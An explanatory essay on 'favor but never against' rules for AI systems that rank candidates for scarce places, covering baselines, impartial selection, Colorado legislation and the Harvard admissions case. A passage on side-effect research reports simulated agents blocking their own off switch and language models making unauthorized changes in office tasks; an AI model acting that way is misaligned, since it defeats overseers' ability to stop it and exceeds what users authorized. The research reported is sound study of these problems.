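# One-sided rules for AI systems that rank people or allocate scarce goods

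## The rule and the problem it meets when places are scarce

Employers, universities, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to score and rank people, and the ranking often determines who gets a job, a course place or a bed. The operators of these systems usually want to limit how they use facts such as age, race or disability. One possible rule lets a system use such a fact to help a person but never to hurt one. This rule causes little trouble when there is enough for everybody, but it is hard to interpret when places are scarce.

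Suppose a job has two applicants, Ana, who is 58, and Ben, who is 34. The employer tells the AI that it may count an applicant's age for them but never against them. On skills, experience and references alone, the AI gives Ben 82 points out of 100 and Ana 80. It then adds five points to Ana's score because the employer believes that recruiters have long passed over people of her age. Ana gets the job with 85 points to Ben's 82.

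Ben's score stayed at 82 throughout, but he would have got the job if the AI had ignored age. His unchanged score suggests that the AI did not count age against him, the outcome suggests that it did, and the employer's wording does not settle which matters. American universities faced the same difficulty over race. As the legal scholar Deborah Hellman recounts in *The Zero-Sum Argument, Legacy Preferences, and the Erosion of the Distinction* (2023), they told the Supreme Court that race was sometimes a plus in admissions and never a minus, a defence that Chief Justice John Roberts found "hard to take seriously".

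### The terms

The rule governs how a system uses certain facts about a candidate, called *factors*, which can be recorded or inferred. A date of birth on a form is a recorded factor, and an age that the system works out from a graduation year is an inferred one. A factor can also be something other than a personal trait, such as whether the applicant or a chatbot wrote the résumé.

A *one-sided rule* forbids using a factor against a person but permits using it in the person's favor. A cinema that charges pensioners less, and would never charge them more, follows a one-sided rule about age. A *two-sided rule* forbids using the factor in either direction. An orchestra that auditions players behind a screen follows a two-sided rule about sex, because a panel that cannot see the players cannot use their sex for or against them.

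A system uses a factor in the *favor direction* when this raises a candidate's chance (the pensioner's discount) and in the *harm direction* when it lowers it (a surcharge). The change is usually measured from the *no-use baseline*, the result the system would have given had it ignored the factor. In the cinema, this is the full ticket price. For Ana and Ben, it is a score of 80 for Ana and 82 for Ben, with Ben getting the job. A different baseline can change the verdict, so a rule that doesn't state its baseline leaves room for dispute about whether a use is a favor or a harm. For example, if last year's recruiters marked Ana down for her age, a system that ignores age would look like a favor to her compared with them.

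The *protected value* is the value of a factor that the rule forbids using against people, such as "over 40" where the factor is age. The employer's instruction is flawed partly because it named no protected value. If it had protected only applicants over 40, Ben's loss would not have violated it, because he is 34.

In a *zero-sum allocation*, the number of places is fixed, so raising one candidate's chance of getting a place lowers the other candidates' chances by the same total amount. The last free table in a restaurant is allocated this way, whereas a driving examiner can pass everyone who drives well. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) includes university admissions, healthcare and corporate hiring among the cases with limited places, and points out that once the places are full, selecting more people from one group means selecting fewer from another. An institution could avoid this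 trade-off by leaving places empty, but that makes some people worse off without giving their places to anyone else.

*Displacement* occurs when a candidate loses a place or rank because the system favored another. Suppose a pharmacy has time to serve only four more customers before closing, and the pharmacist calls a man on crutches forward from the back of the queue. The first three people in line each move back a step and lose a few minutes. The fourth goes home without her medicine. All four lost rank, but only the fourth lost a place, and Ben is in her position.

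### How an AI allocates places

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which regulates automated decisions about people, lists predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings and scores as outputs of these systems. A language model can produce a ranking in three ways, which *ListK* (2026) calls pointwise, pairwise and listwise.

In pointwise ranking, the AI judges each file on its own. In *Can AI Judge You?*, an audit of AI résumé screening, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had models give a shortlist-or-reject verdict, a grade from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. They also had models fill in a checklist that marked the evidence for each qualification as present, absent or unclear. The work grows only in proportion to the number of files, so the method suits large pools. But a system that sees one candidate at a time misses patterns that appear only across the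 list, such as ten finalists who all offer the same thing (*RLPO*, 2026).

In pairwise ranking, the system compares two files at a time, judges which is stronger, and combines the verdicts into an order. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 applicants to 4,950 for 100. A sorting procedure can reduce the number of comparisons, but it still needs many.

In listwise ranking, the AI reads a group of files together and returns them in order. An employer may use more than one method. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) had a model score freelancers' profiles one by one against a project brief, then rank three profiles at a time for the same brief, on the grounds that many recruiters compare candidates with each other.

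A one-sided rule is easier to see at work when the AI scores files separately than when it compares them in pairs. With separate scores, Ana's five points are recorded in her file, and an inspector can confirm that Ben's file didn't change. A pairwise verdict has no such record. If Ana's age counts in her favor, the same verdict counts against Ben, and the output doesn't show that he was disadvantaged because she was favored.

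An order does not yet hand out any places. For that the system needs a cut-off, and it can get one from a pass mark or from the number of places. With a pass mark *t*, candidate *i* gets through if

*s*ᵢ ≥ *t*,

where *s*ᵢ is that candidate's score. Nobody else's score appears in the condition. Suppose the employer would hire everyone who reaches 81. Ana's credit now lifts her from 80 to 85 and over the line, Ben's 82 clears it as before, and both start work. Ana has gained and nobody has lost.

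With a fixed number of places, the cut-off comes from the candidates themselves. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) describes admissions, hiring and promotion in this way: the decision-maker ranks *n* people and selects a fixed fraction *ρ* from the top, which gives *m* = *ρn* places. Leaving ties aside, candidate *i* gets through if

*s*ᵢ ≥ *s*₍ₘ₎,

where *s*₍ₘ₎ is the *m*-th highest score in the pool. With 200 applicants and *ρ* = 0.05 there are ten places, and the tenth-highest score is the cut-off. If a credit moves somebody from eleventh to third, the person who stood tenth drops to eleventh and out, on a score that has not changed.

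Many systems with a pass mark belong in this second group. An employer may announce a pass mark of 70 but have only ten interview slots. If forty people reach 70, thirty of them will not get an interview. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) bases its method on this limit, letting a designer choose only thresholds that capacity allows. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) also starts from the observation that many important machine learning decisions have strict capacity limits. The author of a rule should therefore ask how many places there are before asking what the pass mark is.

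### Why someone would want a one-sided rule

The plainest reason is that the rule targets penalties, the wrong that people complain of most often. Roy and colleagues note that field experiments with job applications have documented discrimination by human recruiters in the United States and India. A model that learns from past decisions can learn the discrimination in them. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, illustrate this with a toy model that uses a candidate's years of experience to predict how highly a recruiter will rate their résumé. Because the training examples contained age discrimination, the model lowered its score for people with very long careers.

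Their remedy is close to a one-sided rule in mathematical form. Let *f*(*x*, *z*) be the score, where *z* is the input of ethical interest and *x* stands for all the other inputs. They require that

*f*(*x*, *z* + *δ*) ≥ *f*(*x*, *z*) for every *x*, every *z* and every *δ* > 0.

If the other inputs stay the same, more of *z* may raise the score or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. This rule is called a *monotonicity constraint*. Wang and Gupta use it to express the moral principles that a system should not penalize good attributes and that it may favor the less fortunate. They call the approach deontological, meaning that it restricts how the model may treat an individual, whereas most work on fairness in machine learning sets targets for group averages. The constraint applies only to scores, so Ana and Ben's employer could satisfy it and Ben would still lose the job.

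A one-sided rule also lets a system correct for disadvantage. If an applicant has a two-year gap in their work history because of treatment for a disability, the system can make allowance for it, whereas a system barred from using disability at all must treat the gap as it would anyone's. A one-sided rule also leaves room for remedies for past exclusion. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was partly one-sided in this way. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that "disfavors" people on grounds such as age, race or disability, and it exempted the use of a system solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". This exemption was narrower than a general permission to favor, because it covered bringing more people into the pool but did not mention raising anyone's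 score once they were in it.

A one-sided rule also resembles a moral view many people hold, that doing harm is harder to justify than failing to help. The rule forbids the system to mark Ana down for her age but leaves it free to help her or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out Warren Quinn's version of the view, in which people have a stronger right against being harmed than against being left without aid, so overriding it takes weightier reasons. Philosophers dispute this view. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin with one who finds his cousin drowning and lets him die, and judged the two equally bad. Quinn's answer is that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one kind is harder to justify. The analogy fits a choice between hurting Ana and not helping her, but the employer's choice also involves Ben, and whether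 helping her harms him is a separate dispute.

### Why others prefer a two-sided rule

Some critics see no reason to treat a favor more gently than a penalty when, as with Ana and Ben, favoring one applicant denies another the job. The US government has made this argument against a 2024 Colorado law. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued over the law, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to intervene, alleging that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law*, the complaint argued that in zero-sum settings such as hiring and admissions, making an algorithm more favorable to one demographic group makes it less favorable to another. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department directed this argument at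 the law's liability for statistical disparities, which it said would force developers to engineer their models by race and sex, and challenged the law's exemption for diversity separately.

Colorado has since replaced the law. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the 2024 act will not take effect and that its successor, in force from January 1, 2027, replaces the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination with requirements for notices and disclosures. The General Assembly left the state's existing anti-discrimination law in place.

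Other people derive a two-sided rule from the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. On this view Ana and Ben, who are two points apart on everything the job requires, should stay two points apart. Wang and Gupta accept that the principle matters, but their aim is to ensure that any unequal treatment runs in the right direction. They also contrast their constraint with *counterfactual fairness*, which is two-sided. It requires the distribution of the model's outputs to stay the same when a protected attribute changes and everything that does not causally depend on it is held fixed.

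A two-sided rule is also easier to check. If an inspector changes only the age on Ana's file and her score moves, the system has used age and broken the rule. Under a one-sided rule, the inspector also has to know which way the score should have moved, which ages the rule protects, and how to judge Ben's case.

### What the author of a one-sided rule has to do

Someone who still wants a one-sided rule has five tasks. Their order matters because a mistake in an early one spoils the later ones.

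1. Test whether the rule is coherent. With one job to give, can an AI favor Ana and still obey "never against" for Ben? The answer depends partly on arithmetic and partly on whether Ben's loss counts as a harm that the system did to him.
2. Choose whom to protect. "Age" could shield people over 40, people under 25 or everyone, and in a fixed pool these are very different promises.
3. Write the rule. The author has to state the baseline, say how large a favor may be and when it applies, and fit the wording to the setting. A rule for hiring will not carry over unchanged to a hospital with one free bed.
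4. Look for ways round it. An AI that may not take five points from Ana could give five points to every applicant except her, and she would end up in the same place.
5. Test the system. The author needs to see what the AI does with files that differ only in the factor, since a model can have the rule in its instructions and still break it.

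## Can the rule be kept when the number of places is fixed?

When the number of places is fixed, no system can keep a promise that nobody will be worse off because a factor is used, unless the factor changes nobody's chances. An employer can still make a narrower promise, either that the use of disability as a factor will never make disabled applicants worse off, or that no applicant's own disability will lower that applicant's chance.

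### A bonus and a penalty can pick the same people

Suppose six people, A to F, apply for three traineeships. Only D and F are disabled. An AI that ignores disability gives the scores in the third column below and selects A, B and C. The employer is considering two policies. One adds four points to every disabled applicant's score, and the other subtracts four points from everyone else's.

| Applicant | Disabled | Score ignoring disability | Score with the bonus | Score with the penalty |
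|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 90 | 90 | 86 |
| B | no | 84 | 84 | 80 |
| C | no | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| D | yes | 77 | 81 | 77 |
| E | no | 75 | 75 | 71 |
| F | yes | 72 | 76 | 72 |

Both policies select A, B and D. They even put all six people in the same order (A, B, D, C, F, E), because each applicant's score is exactly four points lower under the penalty than under the bonus. Write *s*ᵢ for the score that ignores disability, *b* for the size of the adjustment, and *h*ᵢ for a number that is 1 if the applicant is disabled and 0 otherwise. The bonus gives *s*ᵢ + *bh*ᵢ, and the penalty gives

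*s*ᵢ − *b*(1 − *h*ᵢ) = (*s*ᵢ + *bh*ᵢ) − *b*.

Taking the same *b* from everyone cannot change who is ahead of whom.

With a pass mark, the two policies select different people. If the employer takes everyone who reaches 80, the bonus lets in four people (A, B, C and D) and the penalty only two (A and B). Nobody loses a traineeship because of the bonus, whereas C loses one because of the penalty, which does nothing for D. "Never against" therefore has a clear meaning here, as long as the pass mark stays fixed. If the employer applied the penalty and lowered the mark to 76, the same four people would get in as with the bonus.

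A ranking is different because one candidate's outcome depends on the others', as Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich note in *Fairness in Ranking* (2022). With three places, a rule that lets the AI add points but not deduct them does not protect C, because the AI can still add points to other candidates and move them above C. If the AI returns only an order, as a language model often does, its output would not show whether it had added points or deducted them.

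### Why somebody has to lose

The problem extends beyond these six scores. Let *q*ᵢ be candidate *i*'s chance of a place under the no-use baseline, and *p*ᵢ that candidate's chance when the system uses the factor. These are chances rather than yes-or-no results because some systems draw lots and a language model may return a different order each time it runs.

If the system always fills all *m* places, the candidates' chances add up to *m*, with or without the factor:

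Σ *p*ᵢ = Σ *q*ᵢ = *m*, and so Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) = 0.

Suppose nobody loses, so *p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ is zero or more for every candidate. These differences add up to zero, which is possible only if each of them is zero. So *p*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ for everyone, and nobody gains either.

In the example, the bonus raises D's chance from 0 to 1 and lowers C's from 1 to 0. Tossing a coin between C and D would still lower C's chance by one half and raise D's by the same amount. The argument also works for ranks, since the ranks of six people always add up to 21. The bonus moves D and F up one position each and moves C and E down one each. The zero-sum argument that the Supreme Court heard about race in admissions rests on the same arithmetic.

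The rule "nobody may lose by the use of the factor" is therefore stricter than it sounds. It permits a two-point bonus, which raises D to 79 without changing the order, but only because that bonus helps nobody. Whoever writes the rule usually has to set the bonus before seeing the pool, and any bonus large enough to win someone a place in some pool will take a place from someone else in that pool.

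The rule still allows one use of a factor such as disability, which is to affect who wins together without changing anyone's chance of winning. Suppose four applicants tie for two places, and two of them are disabled. A simple lottery gives each applicant a one-half chance. A lottery that draws one winner from the two disabled applicants and one from the other two also gives each a one-half chance, but it guarantees that one winner is disabled and one is not.

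### Protecting only some of the candidates

A rule that protects fewer people can avoid the proof's conclusion. If the protected value is "disabled", the rule requires *p*ᵢ ≥ *q*ᵢ only for D and F, so their gains can come from the other four.

Any bonus that is the same for every disabled applicant keeps this rule, including the four-point bonus. It doesn't change the order among disabled applicants and can only move them up relative to everyone else. A bonus that varies among disabled applicants can break the rule. Suppose C were disabled too, and the employer gave the four points only to people with D's kind of disability. D would again overtake C, and C would lose a place that C would have had if the system ignored disability.

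Because the bonus and the penalty are equivalent, the rule also permits the four-point penalty on A, B, C and E when there are three places. If the rule's author dislikes that result, forbidding penalties by name won't prevent it, since an equivalent bonus would give the traineeships to the same people. The author can limit how far the order moves, for example by capping the size of the adjustment.

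### The own-factor test

The other promise that survives concerns one file at a time. The *own-factor test* changes one candidate's factor, keeps every other file the same, and looks at whether that candidate's own chance falls. For the protected value "disabled", the system passes if

*p*ᵢ(disabled, others) ≥ *p*ᵢ(not disabled, others)

for every candidate *i* and every combination of the other files. With the four-point bonus, D has 81 points and a place. Without the disability, D would have 77 and C would keep the place, so D's disability has helped D. F gets no place with it or without it. The bonus passes.

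This test changes only one applicant's file, while the comparison with the no-use baseline changes everyone's at once. In the uneven bonus example, if C is disabled but gets no points for it, deleting C's disability makes no difference to C, so the system passes the own-factor test. But C has still lost a place that the no-use baseline would have given. A rule meant to protect disabled applicants from being displaced by each other therefore needs the comparison with the baseline as well.

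The test must also check each person's chance of getting a place, not just their score. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, make the same point about a vote in which colleagues nominate each other and the most nominated person wins. A colleague's vote cannot change her own tally, but it changes her rivals' tallies and so her standing. Similarly, an AI that reads all the files together could leave D's score alone but raise C's when D's file mentions a disability. If the system scores each file separately, this cannot happen, and a monotonicity constraint of the kind Wang and Gupta propose is enough to pass the test.

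Economists who study India's reserved college places have used a version of the test for some years. *How to De-Reserves Reserves* (2021) holds that an admissions rule respects the spirit of affirmative action only if reporting membership of a reserved group never hurts the member. It also shows that a legal requirement can force a system to fail this test. A 2008 Supreme Court decision required colleges to give certain leftover reserved places to general-category applicants, who are people who don't claim membership of a reserved group.

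For example, a college has one open place, one reserved for the Scheduled Castes, and one reserved for another group from which nobody applies. The best general-category applicant, with 90 points, takes the open place. Two Scheduled Caste applicants have 85 and 80 points, and the one with 85 takes the place reserved for them. The leftover place then goes to a general-category applicant with 70 points, though the applicant with 80 would have got it if they had not declared their caste.

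Other designs avoid this. *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* (2021) proves that, under its own reserve rule, an applicant who would win a place while withholding some of her eligible traits would still win one if she declared them all.

### Why the test cannot protect every value

The four-point bonus would fail if an author tried to please everyone by running the own-factor test in both directions, so that neither being disabled nor not being disabled may lower a person's own chance. Under the bonus, C has 80 points and no place. If C's file were changed to "disabled", C would have 84 points and get in ahead of D. C therefore misses out on a traineeship because C is not disabled.

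Every other favor also fails the two-way test. The test requires a candidate's chance of a place as disabled to be at least as high as the same candidate's chance as not disabled, and also no higher. The two chances must therefore be equal, so nobody can gain a place by being disabled.

Economists call a selection rule with this kind of independence *impartial*. Holzman and Moulin define it for votes to mean that my message never affects whether I win. *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints* (2024) states it in terms of my chance of winning, and Moulin, in *Impartial Peer Evaluation*, extends it to rankings, where my report cannot affect my rank. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, study it for the selection of several winners. These authors want to stop people from voting strategically, but part of Holzman and Moulin's analysis treats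 the vote as a message with no meaning of its own, so a recorded factor can take its place.

With two candidates and one place, impartiality rules out every use of the factor. Take Ana and Ben, the two applicants of different ages who wanted the same job. Ana's chance may not depend on her own age, so it can depend only on Ben's. Ben's chance can depend only on Ana's age. But the two chances add up to 1:

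*p*(Ana) = 1 − *p*(Ben).

The left side stays the same when Ana's age changes, and the right side stays the same when Ben's age changes. Since the two sides are equal, neither can change when either age changes.

Suppose there are three candidates, and the system gives the job to the second if the first is over 40 and to the third otherwise. It ignores the other two ages. No candidate's age affects their own chance, but the first candidate's age determines which of the others gets the job. Holzman and Moulin prove that, for three candidates and no lottery, an impartial rule either always picks the same winner or uses one candidate's message to choose between the other two. With four or more candidates, there are impartial rules under which anyone can win and every candidate's message can affect who does.

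The odd three-candidate rule is a standard example in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for allocating goods. It violates *non-bossiness*, a condition Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein introduced in 1981. As defined in Thomson's *Non-bossiness* (2014), the condition requires that a change in one person's preferences that doesn't change their own assignment must not change anyone else's. If the condition is applied to factors such as age instead of preferences, it forbids using the first candidate's age to choose between the other two.

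Adding non-bossiness to the two-way own-factor test produces a two-sided rule. The test ensures that changing a person's factor never changes that person's result, and non-bossiness then ensures that it changes nobody else's. An inspector could therefore change every factor in the pool, one file at a time, without changing the outcome. This also explains the case of Ana and Ben, where non-bossiness holds automatically because, with two people and a fixed total, a change that leaves one person's share the same must leave the other's the same.

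It is less clear whether the author should want non-bossiness. Thomson doubts that it has much value beyond making proofs easier, and observes that the "bossy" person in the standard example never gets anything. Holzman and Moulin welcome bossiness because they think a voter's opinion should influence which colleague wins. But an applicant's age is not an opinion about the other applicants, and it is hard to see why it should affect which of them gets a place.

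But some sensible policies do have this effect. Suppose the employer wants at least one disabled trainee and otherwise selects by score. It selects A, B and D, passing over C because D is the only disabled candidate of the four. If B were also disabled, A, B and C would meet the aim, and the employer would select them instead. B's disability therefore decides between C and D, even though B gets in either way.

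An author who wants the AI to favor anyone must therefore name the value that the rule protects. If the rule protects every value, the factor can still influence the result, but no one can benefit from their own value of it.

### Gains and losses compared with what?

The proof took as given the no-use baseline, which is what the system would have done without the factor. In practice there are at least four ways to work out this baseline, and they can give different answers about whether a protected person has lost out.

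Suppose the employer's model learned from the ratings of past recruiters, who marked disabled applicants down by six points, and now does the same. The employer adds a three-point bonus to compensate. D's 77 points for skills fall to 71, then rise to 74 with the bonus. E has 75, so if there are four traineeships, E gets the last one. The employer says that it gave D a bonus. D also has a two-year gap in employment because of the disability, which affects two of the baselines.

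| Baseline | How to obtain it | D's score | Who gets the fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Use the past recruiters' own way of rating | 71 | E |
| Model retrained without the factor | Train a new model on the same ratings, leaving out the disability field | 73 | E |
| Factor deleted | Blank the disability field in every file and run the existing model | 76 | D |
| Factor set to a neutral value | Enter "not disabled" in every file and run the existing model | 77 | D |

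D has gained points and lost nothing if the baseline is the status quo or the retrained model, but has lost a traineeship because of the system if the baseline is either of the other two.

The status quo is easy to observe, but a system that discriminates only a little less can look generous by comparison. This baseline is suited to judging whether the new system is an improvement, which is a different question from whether it follows a one-sided rule.

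Retraining a model without data on disability can preserve the same discrimination, even though it seems like the most thorough way to remove the factor. The new model has no data on who is disabled, but it can learn that recruiters gave low ratings to people with gaps in their employment, and those gaps can stand in for disability. In the table, it takes four points from D for the gap. Retraining also changes how the model weighs everything else, so some candidates may move in the ranking for reasons that have little to do with disability. An employer who rents a language model from another company usually cannot retrain it from scratch.

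Deleting the factor is easy and is the natural choice when the factor appears in free text, such as a sentence in a cover letter. The model may still infer what is missing. In this example, it treats the gap as a weak sign of disability and takes off one point. A blank field may also affect the score if, in the training data, people who left it empty differed from people who filled it in.

Entering the same neutral value in every file avoids leaving the field blank, but someone has to choose that value. The choice does not matter if the model simply adds or subtracts a fixed amount for disability, because everyone's score moves equally. It does matter if disability changes how the model treats other facts. For example, suppose a model lowers scores for employment gaps, but not for disabled people. If every file says "disabled", nobody is penalized for a gap, and if every file says "not disabled",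 everyone with a gap is penalized, including disabled people.

For a factor recorded in its own field, the best default of the four is to substitute a neutral value, because this needs no new model and leaves no blank for the model to interpret. The rule should specify the value, and a careful inspector will try more than one. For free text, deleting the factor is better, provided that the inspector also looks for other facts that reveal it.

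The own-factor test needs none of these baselines, because it compares two versions of one file. It detects the problem in this example. If D's file is changed to "not disabled", D has 77 points, passes E and gets the fourth place, so the employer's bonus only reduced the penalty for being disabled.

### The same question in research on AI side effects

AI safety researchers met the problem of baselines when studying agents that do damage while pursuing a goal. An agent told to carry a box across a room may break a vase that nobody thought to mention. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtracted from the agent's reward a penalty proportional to how far the world had moved from a baseline state. They compared three baselines in small simulated grids.

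The first baseline was the state of the world when the agent started. In one grid, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Under most of the penalties that used this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the person eating the sushi would have changed the world from its starting state. A status quo baseline for hiring has a similar weakness, because it penalizes the system for every difference from last year, including those caused by a new pool of applicants.

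Their next baseline was the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. This stopped the agent from interfering with the sushi, but in another grid it made the agent undo its own work. The agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, and then, under several of the penalties, put the vase back to break because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The third baseline was the world as it would have been if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and it avoided both faults.

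The researchers also had to decide which changes to count. Their measure, *relative reachability*, counts only reductions in what the agent can still bring about:

*d* = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*₀(*s*) − *R*(*s*), 0).

Here *N* is the number of possible states of the world, *R*₀(*s*) is how easily the agent could reach state *s* from the baseline, and *R*(*s*) is how easily it can reach *s* now. If a state has become easier to reach, the max sets its term to zero, so the penalty counts only reductions. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) penalized change in both directions instead. Krakovna and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid where the agent could block its own off switch. They found that, with the do-nothing baseline, agents penalized only for reductions blocked the switch, while agents penalized for all change did not. The researchers also noted that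 penalizing all change can stop an agent from making improvements.

A penalty on reductions looks like a one-sided rule, and a penalty on all change like a two-sided one. For an AI that hands out a fixed number of places, the difference disappears if the penalty covers every candidate. Total gains equal total losses, so

Σ max(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ, 0) = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|.

The four-point bonus causes one lost place and two changed results. Counting only losses gives half as many as counting all changes and leads to the same judgment of every possible system. In the grids, a penalty for losses can differ from a penalty for all changes because an agent can open new possibilities without closing others.

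Later work found more problems with baselines. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, pointed out that doing nothing is a poor safety baseline for an agent driving on a highway. They also argued that a penalty has to distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones, since a chemical plant that only minimizes the mass of its waste may release mostly toxic waste. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still compares each action with inaction and penalizes only negative changes. But *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) says such measures apply only to fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds.

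*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) specifies which changes the user has authorized in each of 201 office tasks, such as a reply to one particular email. It counts any other change as damage, without using a do-nothing baseline. Eleven language models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

A one-sided rule can use this approach by listing the permitted uses. For example, the AI may add four points to a disabled applicant's score but may not use disability in any other way. An inspector can check compliance with the list without first working out what the system would have done if it had ignored disability. Whoever writes the rule still has to work out beforehand who will lose a place because of the four points, since the list does not show this.

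### When the institution can add places

The proof depends on the number of places being fixed. If an institution adds *k* places, the chances add up to *m* + *k* instead of *m*, and some candidates can gain while nobody falls below the baseline. The Indian Institutes of Technology, India's best-known public engineering colleges, did this from 2018. They created extra seats for women so that the share of women could rise without a cut in the seats open to men.

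An employer can work out how many places it would need by making two lists, one that ignores the factor and one that uses it, and counting everybody who appears on either. For the three traineeships, the lists are A, B, C and A, B, D, so one extra place covers all four people. A bonus of 15 points would put D, A and F at the top, displacing B and C, and the employer would need two extra places. Each extra place costs money, and a hospital with a single free bed may have no way to add another.

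Adding places also raises the question of the baseline again. Suppose the employer adds two traineeships for disabled applicants, and D and F take them. Nobody has lost anything compared with the original three places, but if all five places had been open to everyone, E, who has 75 points, would have got the place that went to F, who has 72. E's complaint is strong if the employer was going to expand anyway, but weak if it created the places only to take on disabled trainees.

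## Does favoring one candidate harm the others?

Ben would have gotten the job if Ana had not received five points for her age. But the employer may only have declined to use age *for* Ben, rather than used it *against* him. American law relied on this distinction for years. Under *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), a university could count an applicant's race as a plus but not as a negative, which is a one-sided rule.

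### The argument from scarcity

In *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the admissions programs of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Harvard had argued that race was only ever a plus, and compared it to musical talent. The college prefers applicants who are likely to excel in its orchestra, it said, but that doesn't make it a negative to play no instrument. Chief Justice Roberts replied that, by this logic, a college that prefers high grades does not treat low grades as a negative either. He wrote that admissions are zero-sum, so a benefit given to some applicants but not others "necessarily advantages the former group at the expense of the latter".

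Roberts also noted that the universities said both that race affected few decisions and that their classes would look meaningfully different without it. He asked how the use of race could be described as anything but "negative" if some groups would win more places without it. A federal appeals court had found that Harvard's policy reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%. North Carolina's expert testified that race explained 1.2% of decisions on in-state applicants and 5.1% of decisions on out-of-state applicants. That amounts to about 690 of the 57,225 in-state decisions and 5,390 of the 105,632 out-of-state decisions between 2016 and 2021.

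The comparison with grades is hard to rebut, because a college doesn't have to deduct points for poor grades to make them a disadvantage. But the same reasoning makes it a negative to play no instrument, and hardly anyone objects to that. Roberts therefore needed a separate reason for objecting to race, which was that judging people by their ancestry demeans them in a way that judging their violin playing does not. When places are scarce, favoring one candidate means someone else misses out on a place, but whether that person has been wronged depends on the factor and the reason for using it.

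### Sotomayor's dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, denied that race worked this way when a university considered the whole application. She argued that race was one factor among many, and that applicants could also gain from athletic or artistic talent, political outlook, struggles with a disability, or economic background.

Harvard also favored recruited athletes, the children of alumni, the relatives of donors, and the children of its staff, which mostly helped white applicants. These groups made up less than 5% of applicants but around 30% of those admitted. About 68% of these applicants were white, compared with 40% of other applicants. Sotomayor added that relying heavily on grades and test scores worked against minority applicants because of unequal schooling. She described race as a small piece of a puzzle "where most of the pieces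 disfavor underrepresented racial minorities", and called it a myth that the limited use of race put an already advantaged group at a disadvantage.

If a system that ignores race already favors white applicants, it is not clear that its results are a fair baseline for judging whether those applicants have lost anything. Sotomayor made a similar point about *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case that ended legal segregation in schools. She wrote that the Court was leveling the playing field when it ordered all-white schools to admit Black children, not giving those children an advantage at white children's expense.

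She also thought that the majority's rule imposed its own burden on applicants for whom race was central to their identity, because colleges could fully consider every other part of an applicant's identity but not race. Roberts had left applicants free to write about how race had affected their lives, provided that they tied it to a personal quality such as courage, but Sotomayor regarded this as a false promise.

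Her argument doesn't remove the loss. She wrote that the programs achieved their purpose of increasing the number of Black and Latino students, and in a class of fixed size that leaves fewer places for everyone else. The credit for music or sport doesn't compensate for this, because applicants would receive it whether or not the university counted race. Her case is stronger as a claim about what the displaced applicants were entitled to. It fits best when a favor cancels a known penalty, as when an employer restores six points that biased recruiters used to take off. It is harder to apply when nobody has measured the penalty or when the favor exceeds it.

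### How far the zero-sum argument reaches

In *The Zero-Sum Argument, Legacy Preferences, and the Erosion of the Distinction*, Deborah Hellman examines what else follows from Roberts's reasoning. She restates it as the Zero-Sum Claim, which holds that where good outcomes are limited, treating a trait as a plus for one applicant necessarily means treating its absence as a minus for another. She accepts for the sake of argument that applicants without the trait are at a competitive disadvantage, and focuses on the step from a disadvantage to a "negative". Nobody alleged that Harvard subtracted points from anyone. The preference is a minus only in its effect, because places are scarce and some rivals end up with more points.

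American law usually separates treatment from effects. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a trait such as race. *Disparate impact* means that a practice which doesn't mention the trait falls more heavily on one group. Hellman argues that if the effects of favoring some people can make it count as disfavoring others, the two kinds of discrimination are less distinct than courts have supposed.

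She is confident of that much, and then tries out a bolder argument about legacy preferences, which favor the relatives of alumni. Three civil rights groups had challenged Harvard's legacy preference in July 2023 because of its effect on minority applicants. Hellman asks whether they could have gone further and claimed that it made race itself a negative:

1. The preference benefits legacies.
2. Where places are scarce, a benefit to people with a trait becomes a detriment to people without it, if it has that effect.
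3. The preference is therefore a detriment to non-legacies.
4. Legacies are predominantly white.
5. The preference therefore also disadvantages non-white applicants in practice.
6. It is therefore a negative both for non-legacies and for non-white applicants.

Roberts might object that the legacy preference burdens every non-legacy applicant but not every non-white applicant, since some non-white applicants are legacies. Hellman answers by applying Roberts's own test, under which race was a negative because some groups would win more places without the racial preference. She cites a statistical model of Harvard's admissions that predicts the share of underrepresented minorities would rise without the legacy preference.

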